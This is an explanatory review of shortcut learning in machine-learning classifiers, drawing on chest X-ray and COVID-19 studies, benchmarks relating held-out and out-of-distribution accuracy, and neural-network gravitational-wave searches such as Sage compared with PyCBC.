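Two studies of chest X-rays identified specific shortcuts. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, keeping all of each patient's images in the same split. They used the Indiana images only for external testing.

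The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images, 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.815 on the Indiana images. The combined score was higher because pneumonia was more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images were labelled positive, than at NIH, where 1.2% were. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the two collections' pneumonia images, and NIH supplied about 80% of the images without pneumonia. Scoring images only by hospital, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test.

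A network can apply this rule only if it can recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it identified the source of more than 99.9% of the test images from NIH and from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right were especially informative, but the network could identify an NIH image from most regions alone.

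To test whether networks trained to detect pneumonia used this information, the team built five training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|
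| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Held-out AUC rose as the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, while AUC in Indiana was highest when the hospital had no predictive value. The rise in held-out AUC is strong evidence of a shortcut because the team controlled how well the hospital predicted the diagnosis. The evidence that the shortcut made the networks worse in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence intervals for the AUCs of 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

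Training on one hospital's data doesn't necessarily remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

### COVID-19 or the source of the image?

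When COVID-19 appeared, researchers had few X-rays of patients with the disease, and many combined a collection of positive images with an older collection of negative ones. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) point out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that any systematic difference between two such collections predicts the label perfectly, which they call worst-case confounding.

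They reproduced the common design with positive images from a repository of 408 X-rays, gathered mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. They built a second dataset from X-rays taken in the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 images in the positive collection and 96,270 in the negative one. They expected fewer shortcuts in this dataset because both collections came from the same region and research team.

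DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on the first dataset had an average AUC of 0.992 on held-out images and 0.76 on the Spanish data. For networks trained on the Spanish data, the average fell from 0.995 on held-out images to 0.70 on the first dataset. The first group lost about half of its advantage over chance, and the second lost about 60%. AUC also varied more between training runs on the outside data, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05, compared with 0.006 and 0.003 on held-out images. Some of this variation may come from the data, because the team drew new random splits for each run.

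Simpler models showed the same drop, so the size of the network did not explain it. The team also checked whether the drop came from a difference in how positive cases were defined. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labeled positive may have had normal-looking lungs. The drop remained when the team counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

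Attribution maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, highlighted the letters marking left and right, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. The team then edited images to test whether such features affected the output. Replacing the marker in a negative image with one from a positive image raised the network's log odds of COVID-19 from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to almost 50%. The reverse swap lowered the positive image's log odds from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of about 99%. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners raised its log odds by about 6.5. All three changes were much larger than those from nearly all of 1,000 random patches of the same size.

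These edits show that the markers and shoulders affected the output, but the reported figures come from individual images, so they do not measure how much of the overall accuracy depended on these features. The networks may also have learned some real signs of disease, since the maps sometimes highlighted the lungs.

The remaining accuracy on outside data may also depend partly on shortcuts. Networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 in both the training data and the outside data, a network can use it to do well on the outside test without detecting the disease.

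### Why training may favour the shortcut

The features in the two-feature model are equally easy to use, but real features differ in difficulty. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether training favours the easier feature. It measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, one straight piece, a cut at zero, is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands along the axis, the boundary needs four cuts.

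One experiment used images made of two pictures, one above the other. One class combined a handwritten zero with a car, and the other combined a handwritten one with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, and a network trained only on the vehicles reached 95.4% accuracy. Networks trained on the joined images classified them perfectly but had learned only the digits. Swapping the vehicles at random between images left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

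Networks relied on simple features even when this lowered their held-out accuracy. In another experiment, a classifier using only the simple feature could reach at most 95% accuracy, while one using any of the complex features could reach 100%. Networks trained on all the features reached only about 94% to 95% on test data and did not use the complex ones. The same networks reached 100% when Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature. In other experiments, averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks did not help, because they all relied on the simple features.

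Real shortcuts may be simple in this sense, but that is a hypothesis. Morwani, Batra and colleagues note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that such experiments use partly artificial data because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Simplicity bias also can't be the only influence on training, since D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the random seed affected how strongly a model relied on gender.

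*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) examines when training stops favoring a shortcut. It compares learning to compressing the labels into the shortest message that describes both a rule and its mistakes. If a shortcut is right 90% of the time and a complex rule 99%, listing the mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per example for the shortcut and 0.08 for the complex rule. If the complex rule itself takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total message only when there are more than about 2,600 examples.

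On this account, more data can move a network away from a simple shortcut, but if the complex feature is the unreliable one, a smaller training set may keep the network from relying on it. Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks followed the predicted sequence on a partly artificial benchmark. This may also be why more images from the same two sources would not have fixed the COVID-19 classifiers. Their shortcuts made no mistakes on the training data, so a more complex rule could not make up for its extra length by reducing errors.

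Shortcuts can also increase the amount of data needed to learn the right rule. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a label that depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input alone predicts it. It proves that a number of examples that is enough to learn this rule is no longer enough when a simple shortcut is also present.

Simplicity may not be the only property that leads a network to favour a feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks first learn the features that vary most in the raw data. In its coloured images of digits, colour matched the label 90% of the time and accounted for about a quarter of the total variance. Researchers also disagree about where the bias towards simplicity comes from. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes findings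 that networks with random weights already favour simple functions, which would mean the bias comes from their design rather than from training.

### A shortcut for one use may be evidence for another

One could reply that relying on a predictive feature is an error only relative to the intended use. In the two-feature model, a developer whose future data will resemble the training data should use both features, because ignoring x₂ lowers accuracy by eight points. Weights (1, 1) still give higher overall accuracy than (1, 0) as long as less than about 19% of future inputs have the flipped feature. Similarly, a nearby galaxy is useful evidence in a search for supernovae, but it caused errors when the KMTNet networks had to recognise asteroids.

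D'Amour and colleagues accept much of this reply. They say relying on the timing of laboratory tests may cause problems, depending on how stable that pattern is where the model is used. A held-out test cannot show whether the pattern will hold there, so developers need to know why the timing predicts the label and whether that reason will still apply.

A stable feature can still be useless for the intended purpose. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A classifier that detects the tube could score well at every hospital where this is normal practice but might miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

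## When does higher held-out accuracy go with lower accuracy on new data?

Held-out accuracy is most misleading when models gain it by relying on a shortcut that fails on the new data. In the two-feature model, the classifier with the highest held-out accuracy was right only half the time after the shift. Researchers studying real classifiers first found a milder problem on some datasets, where accuracy on new data varied widely and hardly depended on held-out accuracy.

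### Data with no clear line

Camelyon17 contains small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and a classifier must decide whether each image contains tumour. The hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Miller and colleagues tested many models on slides from a hospital not in the training data. Among models with a held-out accuracy of about 95%, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The spread remained when they averaged each kind of model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the relation between held-out accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital. Strong augmentation reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

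Part of the spread may come from the test set, whose effective sample size is smaller than the number of images because images from the same slide resemble one another. Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10 by replacing many different images with altered copies of a few. Doing this to the test set increased the spread far more than doing it to the training set.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied data from several sources whose label proportions change between training and use, as when pneumonia becomes rarer at one hospital and more common at another. It measured each model's accuracy on the group of examples where the model did worst. This worst-group accuracy on held-out data did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy on new data, which the size of the shift predicted well. The comparison used only five training runs with different random seeds, so it could have missed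 a relation that appears among more varied models.

A linear classifier with weights θ shows why noise of equal strength in all directions gave an R² of only 0.44 on CIFAR-10, while noise with the same covariance as the pictures, and so strongest in the directions in which they vary most, gave 0.93. If the inputs of each class vary around their centre with covariance Σ, then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ).

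Adding noise with variance s² in every direction changes the denominator to √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²), which lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on the classifier's weights. If the noise instead has covariance cΣ, the denominator becomes √((1 + c)θᵀΣθ). This divides every classifier's probit value by √(1 + c), so the points stay on a line.

Suppose the inputs have variance 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. One classifier uses only the first direction, a second uses only the other, and both have a held-out accuracy of 95%. Adding noise with variance 0.1 in each direction lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 94.2% and the second's to 69.0%. If the noise has the same total variance but is split between the directions in proportion to their original variances, both accuracies fall to 93.4%.

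### Did earlier studies compare models that were too alike?

Wenzel and colleagues did not find that higher held-out accuracy systematically went with lower accuracy on new data in 172 pairs of datasets. Teney, Lin and colleagues argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that such studies missed this pattern because of the models they chose. A study may include many network designs and still cover only a narrow range of behaviour, since different designs often learn similar features.

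They tested this argument on Camelyon17, using ten copies of one network that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds. In each copy, they retrained only the last layer, a linear classifier that turns the network's internal features into an answer. They trained this layer from random starting values with ten seeds, for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 classifiers.

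They then repeated the retraining with a method that forces classifiers to differ. It trains 24 classifiers g₁, …, g₂₄ side by side and minimises

L = L_classification + λ Σ ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of classifiers and all training images. The gradient ∇gᵢ shows how a classifier's output responds to small changes in each feature. Two classifiers that rely on the same features have similar gradients and a large product, so the added term pushes them towards different features. Teney and colleagues set λ to 10 because this produced a wide range of held-out accuracies.

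For nearly all of the ten networks, longer ordinary training of the last layer raised held-out accuracy but lowered accuracy at the new hospital. Among the deliberately varied classifiers, which covered a wider range, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with held-out accuracy and then fell.

Teney and colleagues next plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks together. The points formed a vertical line because the classifiers had similar held-out accuracies but very different accuracies on new data, a pattern Wenzel and colleagues had reported for some datasets. This plot hid the decline because the networks differed in their overall accuracy at the new hospital, and it no longer showed how each one changed during training.

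This experiment shows that higher held-out accuracy can go with lower accuracy on new data even when the pattern doesn't appear across a collection of models, though the effect among ordinary classifiers was small. Their held-out accuracies differed little, and for some networks the decline in accuracy on new data over epochs is visible only in an enlarged plot. The clearest evidence comes from classifiers trained with a penalty that few developers would use. The decline still matters because developers often use validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. It also differs from what Miller and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10, where longer training raised both accuracies along the same linear trend.

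Teney and colleagues found reversals on four of five further datasets without using the diversity method. In one, a language model sorted abstracts of scientific preprints into 172 subject categories, and the new data came from a different period. Higher held-out accuracy went with lower accuracy on the new period, both between epochs of the same training method and between methods. Some of the trade-off between methods is unsurprising, because one method adjusts the model for changed class proportions, which should help on the new data and lower accuracy on held-out data, where the proportions have not changed.

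Another dataset, Waterbirds, is weaker evidence about real shifts because its makers created the reversal deliberately. They linked two classes of bird to two kinds of background in the training images and swapped the backgrounds in the test images.

### Memorised label errors

Wrong training labels can also make higher held-out accuracy go with lower accuracy on new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues trained more than 400 networks on satellite images selected so that the region of the world partly predicted the label. They corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and tested the networks on a standard test set without this added link.

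Among networks that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher held-out accuracy did worse on the new images. When the labels were clean, networks with higher held-out accuracy did better on the new images. This was also true, though the relation was weaker, when networks were trained on the corrupted labels but kept from fitting all of them by early stopping, stronger regularization or a smaller size. The region shortcut alone was therefore not enough to reverse the relation, and wrong labels reversed it only when the networks fitted all of them.

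To memorise a mislabelled image, a classifier has to distinguish it from similar images with correct labels. Often it can do this only by using irrelevant details, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. Relying slightly on many of them may reduce held-out accuracy only a little, but the errors can add up if the features shift together in new data.

They proved a version of this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and choose the positive class if the total is above zero. Suppose that a classifier uses n nuisance features with weights between τ and M in size, and that its positive totals never exceed C. In the new data, the nuisance features move by an average of at least γ in the direction that lowers the total, with independent random variation of scale σ. If C is no larger than τγn, an input with a positive total changes class with a probability of at least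 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²).

With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1, the probability is at least 34% for 30 nuisance features, 71% for 40 and over 99.9% for 100.

More training data can raise held-out accuracy while lowering accuracy on new data, as it did in a simulation with linear classifiers and a constant share of wrong labels. A larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise, so the classifier relies on more nuisance features.

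The proof assumes that the shift runs against the classifier's weights. Miller and colleagues' theorem assumes that the shift's direction is random, so its effects on many features nearly cancel. Sanyal and colleagues reply that exact cancellation is very unlikely, but partial cancellation could still leave an effect too small to matter. A shift that lowers the total of every input also makes inputs in the negative class less likely to be misclassified, so the bound describes only errors on the positive class.

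The label noise in the satellite experiment was also extreme. In a second experiment, with coloured images of digits, the relation stayed positive at low noise levels and reversed only at higher ones. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten well-known test sets, and neither experiment shows that this much noise would reverse the relation in ordinary practice.

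### Searching for examples that reverse the relation

Models with higher held-out accuracy can do better on a test set of new data overall but worse on many of its examples. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, introduces a method called OODSelect to find such examples.

For each dataset, the method starts with between 710 and 4,200 models trained on the same data. The team measures each model's held-out accuracy and runs it on every example from the new source. The results on the new source form a table Z with one row per model and one column per example, where Zᵢⱼ is 1 if model i labels example j correctly and 0 otherwise. A small invented table shows what the method is used to find.

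| Model | Held-out accuracy | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Example 5 | Example 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 85% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 90% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On all six examples, the models score 33%, 50% and 67%, in the same order as their held-out accuracies. On examples 1 and 2 alone, they score 100%, 50% and 0%.

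OODSelect looks for the subset of a chosen size S that gives the lowest correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the subset, both on the probit scale. Trying every subset is impossible. The number of ways to choose 55,000 images from 71,433 has more than 16,000 digits. The team therefore replaces each yes-or-no choice with a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, so that a computer can improve all the weights gradually by following the slope of

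correlation(held-out accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)².

The added term penalises selections whose weights do not add up to S. This procedure may not find the lowest possible correlation, so another subset may show a stronger reversal.

The team uses 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to choose the search settings and the remaining 20% to measure the final correlation. If a subset shows a negative correlation only because of errors peculiar to the models used in the search, that correlation should disappear in the final measurement.

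The largest reversal was in chest X-rays, where models trained on four collections were tested on detecting abnormal findings in a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 on all 71,433 images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). The paper's full results give a weaker correlation of −0.46 for a subset of this size, with a standard error of 0.14. They also include a smaller but much clearer reversal, with a correlation of −0.99 on a subset of 30,000 images.

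The correlations in the table come from the full results. For each test set, the table shows the largest subset that the team reports with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the rank correlation on that subset, which uses only the order of the models and so is less sensitive to a few unusual models.

| New data | Correlation, all examples | Size of subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
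|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another collection | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs of objects from another collection | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
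| Animals at another camera trap | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches, after training on other styles | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The team concludes that unusual models do not drive its results. This holds for most rows, but the rank correlation is positive for the sketches and for hospital 5. Both measures are clearly negative for a subset of 15,000 images from hospital 5. The only comparable subset of the sketches has 20 images.

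### Would any search find a negative subset?

An obvious objection is that a method designed to find negative correlations will find them. The objection is partly right, and some simple algebra shows how far it goes. Before the probit transformation, the covariance between held-out accuracy and accuracy on a subset is

(1/S) Σ cⱼ,

where the sum runs over the selected examples and cⱼ is the covariance, across models, between held-out accuracy and being right about example j. A single example with a negative cⱼ is enough to make a negative subset. The existence of such a subset is therefore unremarkable, and what matters is how large it is and whether the negative values are real or due to chance.

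In one of several comparisons, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 for random subsets of 55,000 X-rays, so taking a subset does not itself reverse the relation. This does not answer the objection, however, because choosing a random subset involves no search.

They also selected the examples that the largest number of models got wrong. For small subsets of these examples, the correlation was usually near zero, but it rose to 0.84 for a subset of 55,000 X-rays. Difficulty alone therefore does not explain the reversals.

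The measurement on unseen models is the strongest evidence that the negative values of cⱼ were not accidents of the models used in the search, because such accidents would average out in other models. The correlations stayed negative, though weaker, even when the team searched with some families of network and measured with others. For the X-rays, this shows that the positive relation in the full set depends on fewer than a quarter of the images.

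The team held back some models from the search but reports no test on held-back images. The results therefore apply to the selected images and do not establish that better models do worse on any recognisable kind of image. A stronger test would describe such a kind, collect new examples of it and check whether better models do worse on those too. The X-ray records help only a little with the description, since one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected images and 61% of all images. For the photograph datasets, the team tried to generate descriptions automatically and got inconsistent results.

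The cause of the reversals is also uncertain. The team attributes them to shortcuts, but wrong test labels could produce similar reversals, since a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. The most-misclassified examples don't rule this out, because an example that every model gets wrong cannot produce any correlation. Another of the team's results does count against wrong labels as the cause. Among models that link images to text and were not trained on these tasks, held-out accuracy and accuracy on the selected X-rays had a correlation of 0.94. If wrong labels dominated the subset, the better of these models should also have done worse on it. But the datasets are public and may have been in these models' training data.

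A correlation also does not measure how much accuracy changes. A value of −0.99 means the models fall close to a declining line, but accuracy could drop along that line by one percentage point or by thirty. For a hospital whose patients resemble the full X-ray set, the model with the higher held-out accuracy is still the better choice on average, though some groups of patients may be worse off.

### Lines made by models that always give the same answer

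A strong statistical relation can also appear when many of the models have learned nothing useful. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict from census data whether a working adult in the United States earned more than $50,000 a year. The training data came from California, and the new data came from other states and Puerto Rico. The team turned each row of the table into a sentence, used a language model to convert the sentence into an embedding (a list of 4,096 numbers), and trained the classifiers on the embeddings.

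Many of these classifiers collapsed, giving the same answer for every person. A collapsed classifier's accuracy is the share of people for whom that answer is correct, so all classifiers that collapse to the same answer have identical accuracies and occupy one point on the plot. In one comparison between California and Puerto Rico, about 62% of the classifiers had collapsed. R² was much higher than for the same types of classifier trained on the original table, even though the classifiers that had not collapsed were far from a line.

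Suppose 62% of the models lie at a single point and the other 38% form a round cloud in which the two accuracies are unrelated. If the centre of the cloud is three of its standard deviations from the point on each axis, R² for all the models together is 0.72, because the fitted line connects the point to the cloud.

R² does not depend on whether the line rises or falls, so the same artefact could be mistaken for a reversal. A far larger share of people earned less than $50,000 in Puerto Rico than in California, so always predicting "less than $50,000" was among the most accurate strategies in Puerto Rico but a poor one in California. A program that always answers "noise" has the same advantage in a signal search.

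Removing collapsed classifiers, which always give the same answer, is an easy precaution. Mattioli and colleagues also plotted the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over both classes. A collapsed classifier scores lower on this measure because it finds no members of one class, but misleading correlations remained. The study is a small workshop paper with examples chosen to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how many of the published lines relating the two accuracies are due to collapsed classifiers. They are unlikely to explain the lines for ImageNet, because always naming one of 1,000 equally common classes would give an accuracy of only 0.1%.

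### Which benchmarks can reveal shortcuts?

Because researchers disagree about how common reversals are, they also disagree about which test sets to use. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with algorithms designed to work on new sources of data. Across seven datasets, carefully carried out ordinary training performed as well as the best of the specialised algorithms. This may be because the algorithms fail to remove shortcuts, or because relying on shortcuts barely lowers accuracy on these test sets, so removing them doesn't help.

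In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues present a theoretical analysis that suggests prioritising datasets on which held-out accuracy and accuracy on new data do not rise together. If a shortcut remains useful in the new data, a model that relies on it more will do better on both tests, so we cannot tell from the two accuracies whether the model uses the shortcut or has learned the intended rule.

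*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes three sets of coloured digit images in which colour is linked to the label with strengths of +90%, +80% and −90%. Standard algorithms have high accuracy on the first two sets and poor accuracy on the third, where the link is reversed. Adding a set with a link of +70% left this gap, while adding one with −80% made accuracy much more even. The same algorithms would have looked successful on a benchmark without a reversed set.

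Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues discuss the opposing argument that a feature which stays useful across most real changes of source is not a harmful shortcut. They answer that an average can hide harm to particular groups. If an occupation is linked to gender in both the training data and the new data, a model that uses gender may score well on both and still be wrong more often about people who do not fit the pattern.

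Both arguments can be correct because they concern different uses of a test. An astronomer who wants to know how a classifier will perform on a new survey needs examples that represent that survey, whether or not the results fall on a line. A researcher who claims that a training method avoids shortcuts needs a test on which using shortcuts lowers accuracy.

Researchers can't estimate how often reversals happen from datasets they chose for lacking a linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on new data. Subsets found by OODSelect may also make new methods look better than they are. OODSelect picks examples on which the ordinary models with higher held-out accuracy do badly, so a model that makes different errors may score higher on them even if it relies on another shortcut.

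## What happens to scientific signal classifiers when the noise, instrument or signals change?

Gravitational-wave searches are a hard test of whether a classifier works outside its training data, because almost everything a detector records is noise, and the noise changes from month to month. The established method, matched filtering, relies on signals calculated from general relativity rather than on labelled examples. Each calculated signal, called a template, is what two merging black holes of given masses and spins would produce in the detector. Search software compares each template with the data at every moment and reports the strength of the match as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Since nobody knows the masses and spins in advance, a search uses hundreds of thousands or even millions of templates.

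If the noise is Gaussian and its properties stay constant, no method detects a known signal better than matched filtering. Real noise drifts and contains glitches, and a loud glitch can match a template well enough to look like a merger. PyCBC, a widely used matched-filter program, therefore also checks whether a candidate's power is spread over frequencies as the template predicts, and whether both LIGO detectors recorded it consistently. A neural network could in principle learn such checks from examples of noise and require less computation.

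### One false alarm a month

A search that uses a trained classifier cuts the detector's data into overlapping windows and scores each one. Its false-alarm rate is the number of noise events per month (or year) that score above the detection threshold. Sage, a neural-network search for merging black holes, moves its window forward 0.1 seconds at a time, so it scores about 26 million windows in 30 days. At one false alarm a month, it can be wrong about only one noise window in 26 million. A classifier with a 2% false-positive rate would flag more than 500,000 windows in that time, although many of these would be neighbours that count as one event.

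Accuracy on a balanced test set is a poor measure of errors this rare, so researchers count the signals that a search finds at a fixed false-alarm rate. The Machine Learning Gravitational-Wave Search Mock Data Challenge gave all entrants the same data. Its most realistic part used 30 days of noise that the two LIGO detectors recorded between April and June 2019. One copy contained only noise, and the other had an injection every 24 to 30 seconds, or very roughly 96,000 in total. Scores on the noise-only copy set the threshold, and each search was judged by how many injections it scored above that threshold in the other copy. Most injections were too faint to find, and PyCBC detected only 3,857 in total at one false alarm a month.

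This procedure sets a new threshold on the new noise. If a network gives the new noise higher scores, the threshold rises, which keeps false alarms within the search's limit but makes it miss more signals. The challenge therefore measures how well a network still separates signals from noise after the change. It doesn't show whether a threshold chosen on old data would still give the intended false-alarm rate.

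*Identifying and Mitigating Machine Learning Biases for the Gravitational Wave Detection Problem* (Nagarajan and Messenger, 2025) reports that the learned searches in the challenge reached at most about 70% of PyCBC's sensitivity in real noise at one false alarm a month. The gap was much smaller in simulated Gaussian noise, where the best learned searches reached up to 95% of the sensitive distance of matched-filter searches, according to *Deep learning search for gravitational waves from compact binary coalescence* (Mobilia, Dal Canton and Guidi, 2026). Sensitive distance is the radius of a sphere with the same volume as the space in which a search can detect mergers. If the 70% is also a ratio of distances, the best learned search covered about a third of PyCBC's volume, since 0.7³ is 0.34.

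### A score that favours heavy black holes

AresGW, a network from one of the teams in the challenge, later reached a sensitive distance of 1,574 megaparsecs in the real noise at one false alarm a month, compared with 1,539 for PyCBC. (A megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years.) But it found 2,893 injections, a quarter fewer than PyCBC did.

The two results differ because sensitive distance gives more weight to heavier black holes. The weight depends on the chirp mass, the combination of the two masses that mainly determines how fast the signal's frequency rises:

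M_c = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5).

For two equal black holes, it is 0.87 times the mass of one of them. The sensitive volume is proportional to

Σ (M_c,i / M_c,max)^(5/2),

where the sum runs over the injections found and M_c,max is the largest chirp mass. A detection with a chirp mass of 30 solar masses therefore counts (30/10)^(5/2), or 15.6, times as much as one with a chirp mass of 10. A search that lost fifteen of the lighter signals and gained one of the heavier ones would improve its score.

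The weighting accounts for how the challenge distributed mergers in space. Heavier mergers produce stronger waves, so the challenge placed them farther away, at distances proportional to M_c^(5/6). Volume grows with the cube of distance, so each injection is weighted by M_c^(5/2), and heavier ones represent a larger region of space. The weighted sum is a sensible estimate of volume, but it can hide the fact that a network detects almost no light black holes. Nagarajan and Messenger warn that a plain count of detections has a similar weakness, because it depends on the mix of masses in the test and the real mix is unknown.

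### Eleven sources of bias

Light black holes are harder for a network to detect partly because their signals last longer. The simulated signals begin at 20 Hz, and from there a merger with a chirp mass of 10 solar masses lasts about 4.7 seconds, while one with a chirp mass of 30 lasts about 0.8 seconds. AresGW received only one second of data at a time, so most of the longer signal fell outside each input. Nagarajan and Messenger list this among eleven biases that can make a network learn some signals or some noise better than others.

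Seven of the eleven come from the training data, including the short input and the choice of masses. Drawing both masses uniformly between 7 and 50 solar masses produces very few long signals. The longest last about 11 seconds, but only 25.1% last more than 2 seconds, 4.6% more than 4 seconds and 0.22% more than 8 seconds. The AresGW training set used this mass distribution and contained 38,000 different signals, so only about 84 of them would have lasted longer than 8 seconds even if the input window had been long enough to hold them.

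Training data can also contain too few distinct signals and noise samples, or too few examples of unusual noise to influence the network much. Very faint injections are in effect mislabelled, because they are labelled "signal" but look exactly like noise. Training on more signals than noise encourages false alarms. The last bias in this group is a mismatch between idealised training data and the data the search will run on.

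Two biases come from the network. Long signals are harder to learn because the network must connect features far apart in time. Networks also tend to learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones, which may make it hard for them to tell the end of a merger, where the frequency is highest, from a sharp glitch.

The remaining two come from the experimenter. One is using a score, such as sensitive distance, that favours some signals. The other is overlap between training and test data, which for noise can mean that both contain the same glitches or have the same noise spectrum. A noise spectrum gives the strength of the noise at each frequency and changes with the detector's condition.

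### How Sage was built

Nagarajan and Messenger designed Sage to counter these biases together. It processes 12 seconds of data at once, long enough to contain nearly all of every signal in the challenge. To keep the input manageable, it samples the early, low-frequency part less often than the part around the merger. Each detector has its own network that extracts features at several time scales, and another network compares the two sets of features. Sage also estimates the merger time and the chirp mass, which encourages it to learn how a real signal behaves.

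The software generated a new signal for each training example instead of reusing a fixed collection. Training used 80 million examples. Half contained signals, all with an SNR of at least 5. The noise came from about 160 days of recordings made after the test month, in the same observing run. The team paired noise from the two detectors at unrelated times to get many more combinations. It also "recoloured" 40% of the noise samples by rescaling them to match the noise spectrum at a different time.

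Some noise spectra from the Hanford detector in the test month were stronger than any in the training data. The team therefore trained one version, Sage-Limited, with spectra from the training period only, and another, Sage-Broad, with spectra measured in the test month. Two more versions also used the test month's spectra but were trained on more long signals. For Sage-D4 Metric, the team drew signals evenly across a pair of duration measures throughout training. For Sage-Annealed, it started with uniformly distributed masses and moved to the Sage-D4 Metric distribution in the second half of training.

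| Search | Signals found at ten false alarms a month | Signals found at one false alarm a month | Sensitive distance at one a month (megaparsecs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCBC | 4,364 | 3,857 | 1,539 |
| AresGW | 3,878 | 2,893 | 1,574 |
| Sage-Limited | 4,731 | 3,306 | 1,553 |
| Sage-Broad | 4,760 | 4,290 | 1,638 |
| Sage-D4 Metric | 4,179 | 2,316 | 1,406 |
| Sage-Annealed | 4,280 | 3,341 | 1,519 |

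At a false-alarm rate of one a month, Sage-Broad found 11.2% more signals than PyCBC and 48% more than AresGW. Sage-Broad and PyCBC found 3,344 of the same signals, Sage-Broad alone found another 946, and PyCBC alone found 513.

### What the 11.2% gain depends on

The gain over PyCBC in the number of signals found disappears without noise spectra from the test month. Sage-Limited, which had none, found 14% fewer signals than PyCBC at one false alarm a month, but its sensitive distance was still higher because it found a few more of the heavy mergers.

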